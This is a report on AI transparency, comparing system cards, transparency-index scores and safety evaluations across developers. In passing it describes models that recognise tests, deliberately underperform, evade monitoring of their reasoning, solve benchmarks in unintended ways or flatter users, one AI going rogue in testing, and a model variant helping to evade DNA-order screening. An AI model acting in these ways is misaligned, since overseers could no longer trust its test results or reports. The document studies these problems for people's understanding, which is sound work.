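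EU governments want a shorter overlap between the old and new labels. Under the negotiating position they agreed in November, shops could sell products with the old label for four months after the change, or for 12 months in special cases, such as models that are no longer made (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens energy and tyre labelling rules, targets supply chain accountability*, 2026). The European Parliament must also agree before this becomes law.

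The length of the overlap between old and new labels will matter more at the next rescaling. In 2021 shoppers could identify the old label by its plus signs. Next time both labels will run from A to G, so unless the design changes too, a washing machine with an old A could stand next to a more efficient one with a new C.

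## Are AI developers publishing less about their models?

Appliance makers in the EU must show a product's energy class even when it is bad. AI developers have, until recently, decided for themselves what to publish about their models, much as food companies do with Nutri-Score. The main attempt to measure what they publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard from researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. Its average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

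Part of that fall comes from changes to the index, but part of it is real. Companies disclose least about how they build their models and what happens once people use them. At least one developer has since published much more about its safety tests.

### One hundred questions

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, on which companies can build other products. The index team takes each developer's flagship model and checks what the developer has disclosed against 100 questions, called indicators. Each indicator comes with notes on what counts as a satisfactory answer, and each satisfactory answer earns one point. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, divide the 2025 questions into three groups:

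- 34 cover the resources behind the model, such as training data, computing power and energy;
- 30 cover the model itself, including its size, its risks and how the company released it;
- 36 cover its use, for example how many people use it and how the company handles misuse.

Every indicator counts equally, so a company earns as much for publishing its organisation chart as for publishing the results of its risk tests. Capabilities, risks and safeguards take up most of a system card but account for only 14 of the 100 indicators. A developer could double the length of its safety chapters without gaining a point. A company with a low score therefore discloses nothing on many subjects, but it may still publish its safety tests.

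The team has also changed how it gathers information. For the first edition, in October 2023, it collected public information on ten companies, scored it and let the companies contest the scores. For the second, in May 2024, it asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. On average, each company's report disclosed previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the 21-point rise to these new disclosures. The 2024 average of 58 therefore partly reflects how willing companies were to answer a long questionnaire.

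### How much of the fall is real?

The average for 2025 was 40.69, which is why some accounts give 40 and others 41. The team scored 13 companies that year, including four for the first time: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and Midjourney and xAI 14 each, the lowest scores in the table. Without these four the average would have been about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the 17-point fall. The estimate is rough because the 2024 average also included five companies that the team did not score in 2025.

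The team had also made several indicators stricter, so that a disclosure had to be useful to earn a point, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website. One indicator now requires a company to disclose all of a model's basic properties: input types, output types, size, components and architecture. A company that discloses four of the five presumably earns no point for it. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points on the group of four indicators that includes this one.

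The team also added questions on new subjects, such as how companies monitor their models after release. Twelve of the 34 questions about resources now cover how companies acquire training data, a subject on which they scored badly in both earlier editions.

Finally, fewer companies took part. In 2024, 74% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit reports, but in 2025 only 30% did, and the number of submitted reports fell from 14 to seven. The team gathered the information on the other six companies itself, with help from an AI agent. Two of those six, Anthropic and Mistral, had written their own reports the year before.

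| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 | Submitted its own report in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Down 2 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Down 5 | No |
| Google | Down 6 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Down 14 | Yes |
| Meta | Down 29 | Yes |
| Mistral | Down 37 | No |

AI21 Labs, which sells models to businesses, also lost a few points. Writer, another company that sells to businesses, gained points, as did IBM, whose 95 was the highest score in any edition.

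Missing reports explain at most part of the pattern. Mistral lost 37 points after it stopped submitting one, but Anthropic lost only 5, and Meta lost 29 although it submitted a report. The harder questions lowered the scores of Amazon, Anthropic and Google by at most 2 to 6 points, unless those companies also disclosed more on other subjects. If the questions had a similar effect on OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, most of those three companies' losses came from disclosing less.

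That assumption may be wrong, since a harder question doesn't lower the score of a company that never answered the easier one. Meta had one of the highest scores in 2023, so it had more points to lose.

### Facts that companies stopped publishing

The index gives stronger evidence where a company published a fact one year and withheld it the next. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that training its flagship model took 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, used between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and emitted up to 300 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. In 2025 the company disclosed none of these figures. The index team had left its questions about computing largely unchanged, so harder questions cannot explain the change.

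The effort of calculating the figures is also an unlikely reason. Unlike the calculation for a packet of crisps, the one for a training run is mostly a matter of multiplying the electricity used by the emissions per kilowatt-hour, about 0.4 kilograms at the top of AI21's ranges. A company that rents its computers has to get the electricity figure from their owner or estimate it, but AI21 had evidently done so once.

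AI21 still had the third-highest score in 2025, at 66, up from 25 in 2023. So a company can become more open overall while publishing less about one subject.

Most of Meta's rivals had never been open about their environmental impact. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by members of the index team, lists ten of the 13 companies as disclosing nothing about energy, carbon or water. Meta is not on the list, so it was still disclosing something on the subject even though its total score had halved.

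Of the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

### Late, missing and fuller cards

The index measures a company's disclosures in general, but a buyer is more likely to look for a single document about one model. Stanford HAI gives two examples from 2025 of a major developer failing to provide one on time. In one, Meta released its flagship Llama 4 without a technical report, the paper in which a developer explains how it built and tested a model, though anyone could download Llama 4 and test it themselves.

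Google published a model card and a technical report for Gemini 2.5, but only after a significant delay. British lawmakers then criticized the company over its public commitments to release such documents. A late card does little to help buyers, many of whom will have already adopted the model.

xAI, which now trades as SpaceXAI, has moved in the other direction, though not smoothly. In the 2025 index it disclosed nothing about its training data, its models' risks or its safeguards. The next summer it released two models with cards that cover hacking, biological weapons, self-harm and attempts to get around the model's refusals.

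SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July 2026, six days after Wheatley (2026) reported on the model and its price in *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI*. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, the same day the company announced that model in *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026).

That second date is in some doubt. The trade news site Forkast complained that Grok 4.6 had no formal model card, and said it had pointed out the same gap for Grok 4.5. Forkast may have missed the card, or SpaceXAI may have put it online after the date on the cover. The card existed by 17 August at the latest, because the company revised it that day.

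The Grok 4.6 card has about 40 pages, up from 22 for Grok 4.5. Most of the extra pages report how well the model does at coding, office work and engineering, and SpaceXAI says the card's main purpose is to detail the model's capabilities. The safety chapters also grew, with new tests on biology and on finding security flaws. Despite its focus on capabilities, the card is a large improvement on publishing nothing about risks.

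### Too little time before a launch

Developers rarely disclose how many hours a system card takes, but the pace of the work can be estimated from one employee's record. David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years. He was responsible for the safety reports on 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). If he worked on them throughout his time there, that is an average of one report every three and a half months.

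In an essay for The Atlantic explaining his resignation, Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take the care he thinks is needed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He praised his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, and told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

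Robinson's criticism went beyond the reports. One of his examples was OpenAI's failure to stop an AI from going rogue during testing, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) also mentions. So his departure is good evidence that the people who write system cards work under pressure, but weak evidence that OpenAI left anything out of them.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring of models, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. It did not directly address the pace of launches in its reply, but in the same week it shelved the launch of a model called Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests.

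Another change at OpenAI may affect how much time its staff get to write reports. In 2026 the company put its safety teams under the head of a combined research and safety group, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* quotes Mark Chen, the chief research officer, saying safety work would now have "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions. Critics think a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product than a separate one.

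Hiring more people can only partly relieve the pressure, because developers can't test the final version of a model until it exists. SpaceXAI notes in both Grok cards that, unless it says otherwise, the results come from the final version it deployed. More staff can run more tests at once, but each day of testing still keeps a finished product from earning money while rivals may be launching theirs.

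The SpaceXAI cards show some signs of hurry. Grok 4.6 came out only five weeks after Grok 4.5. In the Grok 4.5 card, the numbering of the coding tests jumps from 2.7 to 2.9. On 17 August, SpaceXAI corrected four sets of results in the Grok 4.6 card. At least three were from the chapters on safety and behaviour, in tests of hacking, honesty and requests about self-harm.

Companies with a longer record of publishing cards also correct them. Anthropic changed two results in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from BrowseComp, a test of whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. An improved check found nine more problems that the model had solved in an unintended way, so the company marked those answers wrong, without rerunning the whole test, and lowered one score from 74.72% to 74.01%. The corrections are small and made the model look slightly worse, which is probably a reason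 to trust the card more, but they required someone to keep working on it after it was published.

### What rivals, courts and attackers could do with the facts

Lack of time can explain why a model card is late, but it doesn't explain well why the card omits facts the company already knows. Meta has far more staff than AI21 Labs and scored less than half as much in 2025. Developers have other reasons to withhold information. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it.

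A rival who knew how much computing a model had needed, and what mix of data, could copy the approach without paying for the failed experiments that led to it. The same concern may explain why companies disclose little about energy use. AI21's figures for 2024 work out at roughly 10¹⁸ operations per kilowatt-hour. Anyone who knows that ratio can estimate the amount of computing from the electricity used, so a company that wants to hide the first has a reason to hide the second.

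Test scores are different because good ones attract customers. Developers also look for them in each other's documents. SpaceXAI took the competitors' figures in its Grok 4.6 announcement from their published system cards and from public rankings. A company therefore has a commercial reason to publish results and withhold details of how it built the model. Wan and colleagues found roughly this pattern, with most companies reporting tests of capabilities and risks but few disclosing much about data or computing.

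An AI company loses little by withholding how it trained its model when nearly all its competitors do the same. The theory of unravelling assumes that buyers suspect a seller who says nothing, but buyers have no reason to single out one AI company for hiding its training data when its main competitors hide theirs. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) came out in the middle of the table. The researchers see a similar incentive here, suspecting that these companies want to avoid the bottom places but have no reason to aim for the top.

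Copyright gives developers another motive for secrecy. Listing the books and websites in a training set could help an author sue, and the sums can be large. Anthropic settled one such case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion. Wan and colleagues mention the lawsuits without blaming them for the secrecy, but the way companies describe their data is consistent with legal caution. SpaceXAI describes the training data for Grok 4.6 as public data, data it generated itself, and other data for which it "has secured the necessary rights". With this description, the company asserts that it is within the law without naming any sources.

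Lawsuits better explain why companies disclose little about their data than why disclosure has recently fallen, because companies were already secretive about data in 2023. IBM, however, described its training data in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it, and gave outside parties such as auditors access to it. That is presumably easier for a company confident of its rights to the data.

The safety argument is strongest for test materials and security measures. Some of the index's questions cover the exact prompts a company uses in its risk tests, or its defences against theft of the model, and full answers could help attackers. A developer can instead publish the result and keep the method private. SpaceXAI did this when it reported that Grok 4.5 had complied with 0.73% of harmful requests under a set of known tricks, without publishing the tricks. Outsiders therefore can't repeat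 the test and have to take the number on trust.

Developers also have an innocent reason to keep test questions secret. Once the answers spread online, a model can look them up or learn them in training, and its score no longer measures what it should. Leaked answers were part of the problem Anthropic had to correct for in BrowseComp.

None of these arguments does much to justify withholding how many people use a model or whether the developer has assessed its benefits. Companies may still have commercial reasons for keeping this information private, but they can't easily claim that publishing it would be dangerous.

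### One card is not 70,000 footprints

Tesco dropped its carbon label because each footprint took months of work and other supermarkets had not joined in. The workload problem applies poorly to AI. Tesco had 70,000 products to measure, while a large AI developer releases a few models a year, or perhaps a dozen, and can often cover a family of them in one document.

If a system card took 50 people a full month, and each of them cost the company $500,000 a year, the card would cost about $2 million. These numbers are made up, but even if the true cost were five times higher, it would be small beside the $350 million to $1 billion that footprints for Tesco's whole range might have cost. An AI developer can also spread the cost over millions of customers, as Walkers did with its crisps.

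Much of the missing information should cost almost nothing to publish, because AI developers already know which data they used and how many people use their products. Safety tests cost money, but developers would want to run most of them anyway before selling a model to businesses.

AI documentation is harder to keep up to date than Tesco's carbon labels in one respect. A carbon footprint is a sum of separate figures, so when a juice maker changes its lorries, the analyst can recalculate the transport figure and leave the others alone. A model's behaviour can't be separated in this way. Extra training to improve its coding may also change how it answers a question about self-harm, so a careful developer has to repeat the safety tests for each new version. SpaceXAI released two versions of Grok five weeks apart, while Tesco's suppliers had two years to cut a footprint before anyone measured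 it again.

Tesco's second reason fits AI much better. On six indicators in 2025, only IBM disclosed enough to earn a point. A customer who cared about those subjects could read what IBM had published, but had no comparable disclosure from another developer.

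## Can one system card be compared with another?

Developers' documents are hard to compare even when they cover the same subject. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish long chapters on whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. These chapters show roughly how worried each company is about its own model, but not which model is the most dangerous.

### Two hours for each card

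In September 2026 the newsletter Free Systems tried to fit the most useful facts about each leading AI model onto a trading card. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, started from 22 model and system cards containing about 476,000 words in total. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, so at most 15 of the 22 can have been system cards, and the rest must have been much shorter. At 250 words a minute, an average system card takes about two hours to read, and the whole collection takes about 32 hours.

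Recent cards differ widely in length and coverage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a contents list that goes up to page 210. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has over 90 pages, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has over 70.

| Card | Published | Pages | A subject it covers at length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | At least 210 | The model's own welfare (27 pages) |
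| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | Over 90 | Loss of human control over the model (at least 30 pages) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Over 70 | Whether people can monitor the model's reasoning (28 pages) |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | About 40 | Coding, office work and engineering |

Anthropic's card for the previous Fable model had 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong.

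Some cards also depend on other documents. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which introduced GPT-5.2 in December 2025, describes the model's safety approach as largely the same as in two earlier cards. Anthropic describes several of its biology tests only in earlier cards, and keeps its full risk assessment in a separate report that covers all its models.

Still, readers now have more information to compare than they did in the summer of 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarized what seven developers had published about tests for dangerous abilities. Anthropic had reported more than ten evaluations on biological and chemical weapons, and DeepSeek had reported none.

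### Three chapters on biological weapons

The biology chapters are a fair test of whether system cards can be compared, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ask nearly the same question in them. Anthropic and OpenAI each use 16 pages to answer it, and Google uses 12.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a lower threshold for help with known weapons and a higher one that mainly concerns new weapons. Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI calls them High and Critical, and defined them in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate tests for each threshold.

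| | Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain a known weapon and use it | Meaningfully helps people with a basic technical background to create a known threat |
| Higher threshold | Can replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the making of a regulated or novel one without human help |
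| Tests | Expert ratings, a team exercise, three automated tests for CB-1 and two for CB-2 | One set of tests for each threshold, plus exploratory tests |
| Conditions | Often an earlier version without safeguards; the final version for the automated CB-2 tests | Highest reasoning setting, if OpenAI followed the practice it described in August |
| Conclusion | Treated as CB-1, below CB-2 | High, not Critical |

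Readers can learn something from how similar the two conclusions are. Both companies think their model might help a non-expert with a known weapon and have added safeguards for this reason, but neither thinks its model has reached the higher threshold. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and again judged it to be below CB-2. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

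But "below CB-2" and "not Critical" are different findings. If a model connected to laboratory robots could produce a known, regulated virus with no human help, it would meet OpenAI's definition of Critical but not Anthropic's definition of CB-2, which covers only novel weapons.

The evidence behind each conclusion is even harder to compare. Anthropic asked experts to rate how much Mythos 5.1 helped them on a scale from 0 to 4, where 3 is as good as consulting a knowledgeable specialist. The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the chemists gave it a 3, and a third gave it a 0. If three chemists can disagree this much about one model, a one-point difference between two companies' panels would mean little.

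Anthropic also paired five biologists with people skilled at using AI models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the work of plant disease specialists from that of general microbiologists. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

OpenAI's exploratory tests measure other things. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one called Bio-Probe, in which the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. Its 21 experimental results come from seven academics who had not yet published them. A second test, EUREKA-Bench, scores how accurate and original a model's new methods in computational biology are. No score on either test could be compared with a panel's rating of 2 out of 4.

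The closest match is a test of whether a model can predict if altered shells of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, will still package DNA. Anthropic used such a test on Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists one with almost the same name. The similar names don't guarantee that the questions, tools or scoring were the same.

Google's chapter also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, and assesses Gemini 4 Argon against "critical" and "tracked" capability levels. At a critical capability level, a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. In Google's 2025 wording, the level for these weapons concerned help to people with low to medium resources, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI define their lower thresholds by technical background. A poor biochemist would fit Google's definition but not the other two, while a wealthy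 group with no scientific training would fit the other two but not Google's. So readers could not tell from Google's verdict whether Argon had reached CB-1 or High.

The definitions also change. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the rules that define Google's levels, the company published four versions of those rules between May 2024 and April 2026. A reader comparing Google's models over time therefore has to check whether the definition of a level has changed.

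### The same test under different conditions

Even a shared test needs shared conditions. Anthropic reports results on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Human experts average 0.22 on it. Anthropic had recently updated its version so that newer models could use their reasoning settings, and published scores from both versions:

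| Model | Older version of the test | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Opus 5 scores higher on the older version and Mythos 5 scores higher on the updated one. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and it is probably right, because both models score far above the human experts. But if a rival reported a score of 0.57 for its model, a reader would not know whether to rank it above or below either of them.

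The reasoning setting, which controls how long a model works before answering, can also change a score. In August 2026 OpenAI said it runs safety tests, such as those on mental health, at the lowest setting it offers to users, because most people use the model that way. It tests capabilities at the highest setting, to find their upper limit. Both choices are sensible, but OpenAI's safety scores would not be directly comparable with those of a rival that ran its safety tests at the highest setting.

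A comparison also depends on which version of each model was tested. Anthropic writes on page 15 of its card that it ran all the evaluations in the section on the final version of Mythos 5.1, but on page 17 it explains that several scores come from an earlier version without safeguards, because the normal model tends to refuse questions about weapons. The explanation on page 17 is more detailed and presumably correct, so a reader who saw only the summary on page 15 would have the wrong idea of what Anthropic tested.

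Safeguards can reverse a test result. OpenAI gave SecureBio early access to several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra, all built on the same underlying model. In one test, described in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio asked the variants to help evade the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. The variants with full production safeguards always refused, but one without OpenAI's separate biology filters rarely did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every time.

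Anthropic's card includes a SecureBio test on the same subject, in which Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten viruses. This result is not directly comparable with Astra's refusal of every request, because Anthropic was measuring whether the model could do the task, while the test of Astra measured whether the model was willing to try.

Scores can also change after publication. OpenAI (2026) revised GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, nearly three weeks after the model's release because it had set up the original test incorrectly. On the same day, it noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests, which measure behaviour such as deceiving users, and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Any comparison that uses the original HealthBench results is now out of date.

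Many comparison tables mix results from different testers. Anthropic generally takes its rivals' scores from those companies' publications or from public rankings, and sometimes runs the tests itself. Campsie and colleagues point out that two scores on the same test may come from different subsets of the questions or from runs with different supporting software.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, 2026) shows how much the test procedure affects scores on a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right with one try at each question. When a question counted as correct only if a model got it right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants, the same five averaged 86%.

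The stricter rule lowers the score because the models don't always miss the same questions. If a model always failed the same 3% of questions, it would score 97% under either rule. If it instead had a 3% chance of failing any question on each try, it would get a question right five times in a row with a probability of 0.97⁵, or about 86%, and ten times in a row with a probability of about 74%. A developer that reported the single-try score would therefore appear about 11 points ahead of an equally good rival that reported the consistent one. That gap is larger than the two points that separate the five best models on a single try.

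### Tests that everyone passes

That two-point lead is 11 of the exam's 544 questions, which is also close to the smallest difference the exam can detect. A model scoring 97% has a margin of error of about 1.4 points in either direction from luck alone.

Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. The EU's washing machine label has the same problem because so many machines are in class A. On Free Systems' *Model Cards*, the website with the finished trading cards, GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models must learn unfamiliar games. A much better successor could gain at most a tenth of a point.

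GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, but only 42.4% on another, ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Anthropic also uses both tests. For now, a buyer comparing the two companies' models can learn more from ExploitGym, because scores on it can still rise.

When a test is saturated, a company's judgement matters more than its scores. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an online influence campaign, and the score fell in the range Anthropic associates with one of its risk thresholds. It classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people. Another company could have decided that the same score crossed the threshold, and a reader who saw only the two conclusions would think the models differed.

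Anthropic had good reasons here. A score near the top of an easy test shows that the model has passed, but not how far it exceeds the level the test was built to detect. But a developer that wanted to avoid adding safeguards could give the same reasons, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

Some thresholds don't refer to a score. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach this threshold. A perfect score on ExploitBench may support that classification, but it doesn't by itself satisfy either condition.

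Developers can replace a saturated test with a harder one, but then they can't compare the new model's score with older models' scores. The energy label has the same problem when the EU rescales it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better in a test than it does with customers if it can tell the two apart, an ability AI researchers call evaluation awareness. EU rules forbid appliance software that detects test conditions and changes how the machine runs, but a model can do something similar without anyone having programmed it to.

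All three companies take the problem seriously. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. Google's biology chapter has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, and Anthropic's card has one on whether the model deliberately underperforms in tests for dangerous abilities.

This can put two cards in the wrong order. Suppose models A and B both give harmful answers to 1% of risky requests when they recognise a test, but in real use the rate is 10% for A and 5% for B. If A recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. If B recognises only 10% of tests, its measured rate is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 5%, or 4.6%. A's card would make it look much safer than B, although A gives harmful answers twice as often in real use.

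A reader could correct for this if the cards gave reliable figures for how often each model recognised a test. Researchers usually get these figures by counting how often a model mentions being tested in the reasoning it writes before answering. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the count is a minimum, and it is probably furthest below the true figure for the models that are best at hiding what they notice. Anthropic rates Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

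This affects the biology results too. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than earlier models on the tests for the High threshold. Mowshowitz worried that it might have recognised the tests or underperformed on purpose, though he said he worries about this in general. The model may also have been a little worse at those tasks. Readers can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

### One number for every model

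OpenAI's leaders have suggested a much simpler way to compare models. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and that a company show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported that the yardstick they suggested, perplexity, came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text.

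To calculate perplexity, a tester takes a passage the model has never seen and goes through it one piece at a time, a piece being a word or part of a word. At each step the tester records the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. If there are *N* pieces with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

Suppose a passage has three pieces and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These multiply to 1/64, and the formula gives 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely pieces. A lower number is better, and a model that gave every piece a probability of 1 would score 1.

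Perplexity avoids some of the problems with ordinary tests. No model is close to predicting new text perfectly, so the scores don't bunch together at the top. When OpenAI published its record of the measure in November, the evaluation group METR used it to calculate that progress since early 2026 had been about seven times as fast as from 2022 through 2025. A saturated test would not have shown that acceleration.

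But the score still depends on the passage and on how each model divides it. OpenAI's record uses the company's own code as the passage, which other companies don't have. Models also divide text into pieces of different lengths, and longer pieces are harder to predict. A model with a perplexity of 4 on four-character pieces needs 0.5 bits per character to get the text right. One with a perplexity of 5 on five-character pieces needs about 0.46 bits, so it is the better predictor despite its worse score. Testers can correct for piece length by measuring per character, but all the companies would have to agree on the same method and text.

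Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity does not measure much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well.

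This last objection follows from how developers build models. They first train a model to predict text, and then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks such as writing software. Perplexity measures the first stage. A company that had reached its limit could put its effort into the second stage instead and release a far more capable model with the same perplexity. Kaplan works for a competitor, but that doesn't affect the argument.

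Perplexity would also be of little use to a buyer concerned about safety. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Their perplexity is therefore identical, although Fable is open to everyone and Mythos only to organisations that Anthropic has approved. Altman and Brockman were proposing a limit on capability, and a rough measure might be enough for that if the companies could prevent gaming.

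### Why developers write their own tests

Some of the variety between cards is useful. Campsie and colleagues, who complain about how little the cards have in common, accept that a test used by only one company isn't necessarily bad. Companies often write new tests because the old ones no longer measure the abilities or risks they care about.

Bio-Probe is a good example because it works only while its results stay private. If OpenAI gave the questions to every other developer, scores could be compared across companies, but a leak could make the test worthless.

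A rule that fixed the tests in advance could also force companies to keep reporting results they no longer trust. Anthropic plans to drop its test on evading DNA checks because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory. A common list drawn up a few years ago would probably have included that test and left out evaluation awareness.

The weakness of this argument is that a company that writes a test also benefits from a good result. It can choose the questions, set the passing score and decide when the test has stopped being meaningful, and outsiders often can't repeat the work. The need for new tests doesn't explain why companies run existing ones under different conditions. Companies could all report their settings the same way without giving up their own tests, although agreeing on a common template is a separate problem.

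Anthropic ran the older and updated versions of the virology test on the same models, so readers could see how much of a change in score came from changing the test. Developers might keep scores comparable in the same way whenever they replace a saturated test, though they would have to run both versions for one generation of models.

An outside tester can also give several companies' models the same questions, and SecureBio is well placed to do this. It found that GPT-6.2 Astra's biology scores were mixed compared with those of earlier models, with no clear jump. SecureBio had only 18 days from first access to final report, and OpenAI changed the safeguards partway through.

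## Who reads AI documentation, and does it change what they do?

A system card that takes two hours to read can still do some good if the right people read it. At least six groups might, and each could use it differently:

| Reader | What the document could help them do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Decide when to trust a chatbot's answer |
| Developers building on a model | Choose a model and guard against its weaknesses |
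| Companies and public bodies buying AI | Compare suppliers and set rules for staff |
| Analysts and journalists | Explain the findings to other people |
| Regulators | Spot risks and check a developer's claims |
| Rival AI developers | See how their own models compare |

Researchers have looked for only some of these uses, mostly in small studies. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many people open a system card.

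### Ordinary users

Most people who use a chatbot probably never see its system card. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a proposal for testing how AI affects people, argues that users, parents and doctors are unlikely to consult rankings or technical papers when choosing a system. This is an assumption, but a plausible one, since shoppers ignored even a single number on a detergent bottle.

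Shortening the document helps a little. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) cites a test in which non-experts found long model cards harder to understand than a short one. But in the interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), people who saw prototype AI labels disagreed about whom the labels were for. One found them "informative at a glance", while another thought only developers would be interested.

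A developer can also put a warning in the chat itself, where users will see it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that flattered them. Some saw no label, some saw a notice that they were talking to an AI, and others saw a warning that the chatbot tended to flatter. Some of those warnings also described the effects of flattery.

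The plain AI notice made no detectable difference. The two warnings about flattery lowered people's trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. At 0.18, the average person who saw a warning trusted the chatbot about as much as someone at the 43rd percentile of the group without one. The warnings had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice swayed people, and people felt just as understood by it.

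*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings that appear while someone is using a chatbot, and found a clearer effect on how people judged individual answers. Afterwards, 27 of 45 participants said they were more cautious or less trusting even when the warnings were off, though their overall trust in chatbots hardly changed. These are self-reports, which tend to overstate the effect of labels. Neither study tested a system card, which is far less likely to reach the user at the right moment.

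### Developers on Hugging Face

Developers who build on a model have more reason to read about it. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of what they find, analysed the 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face in October 2022. Fewer than half of the site's models had a card, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

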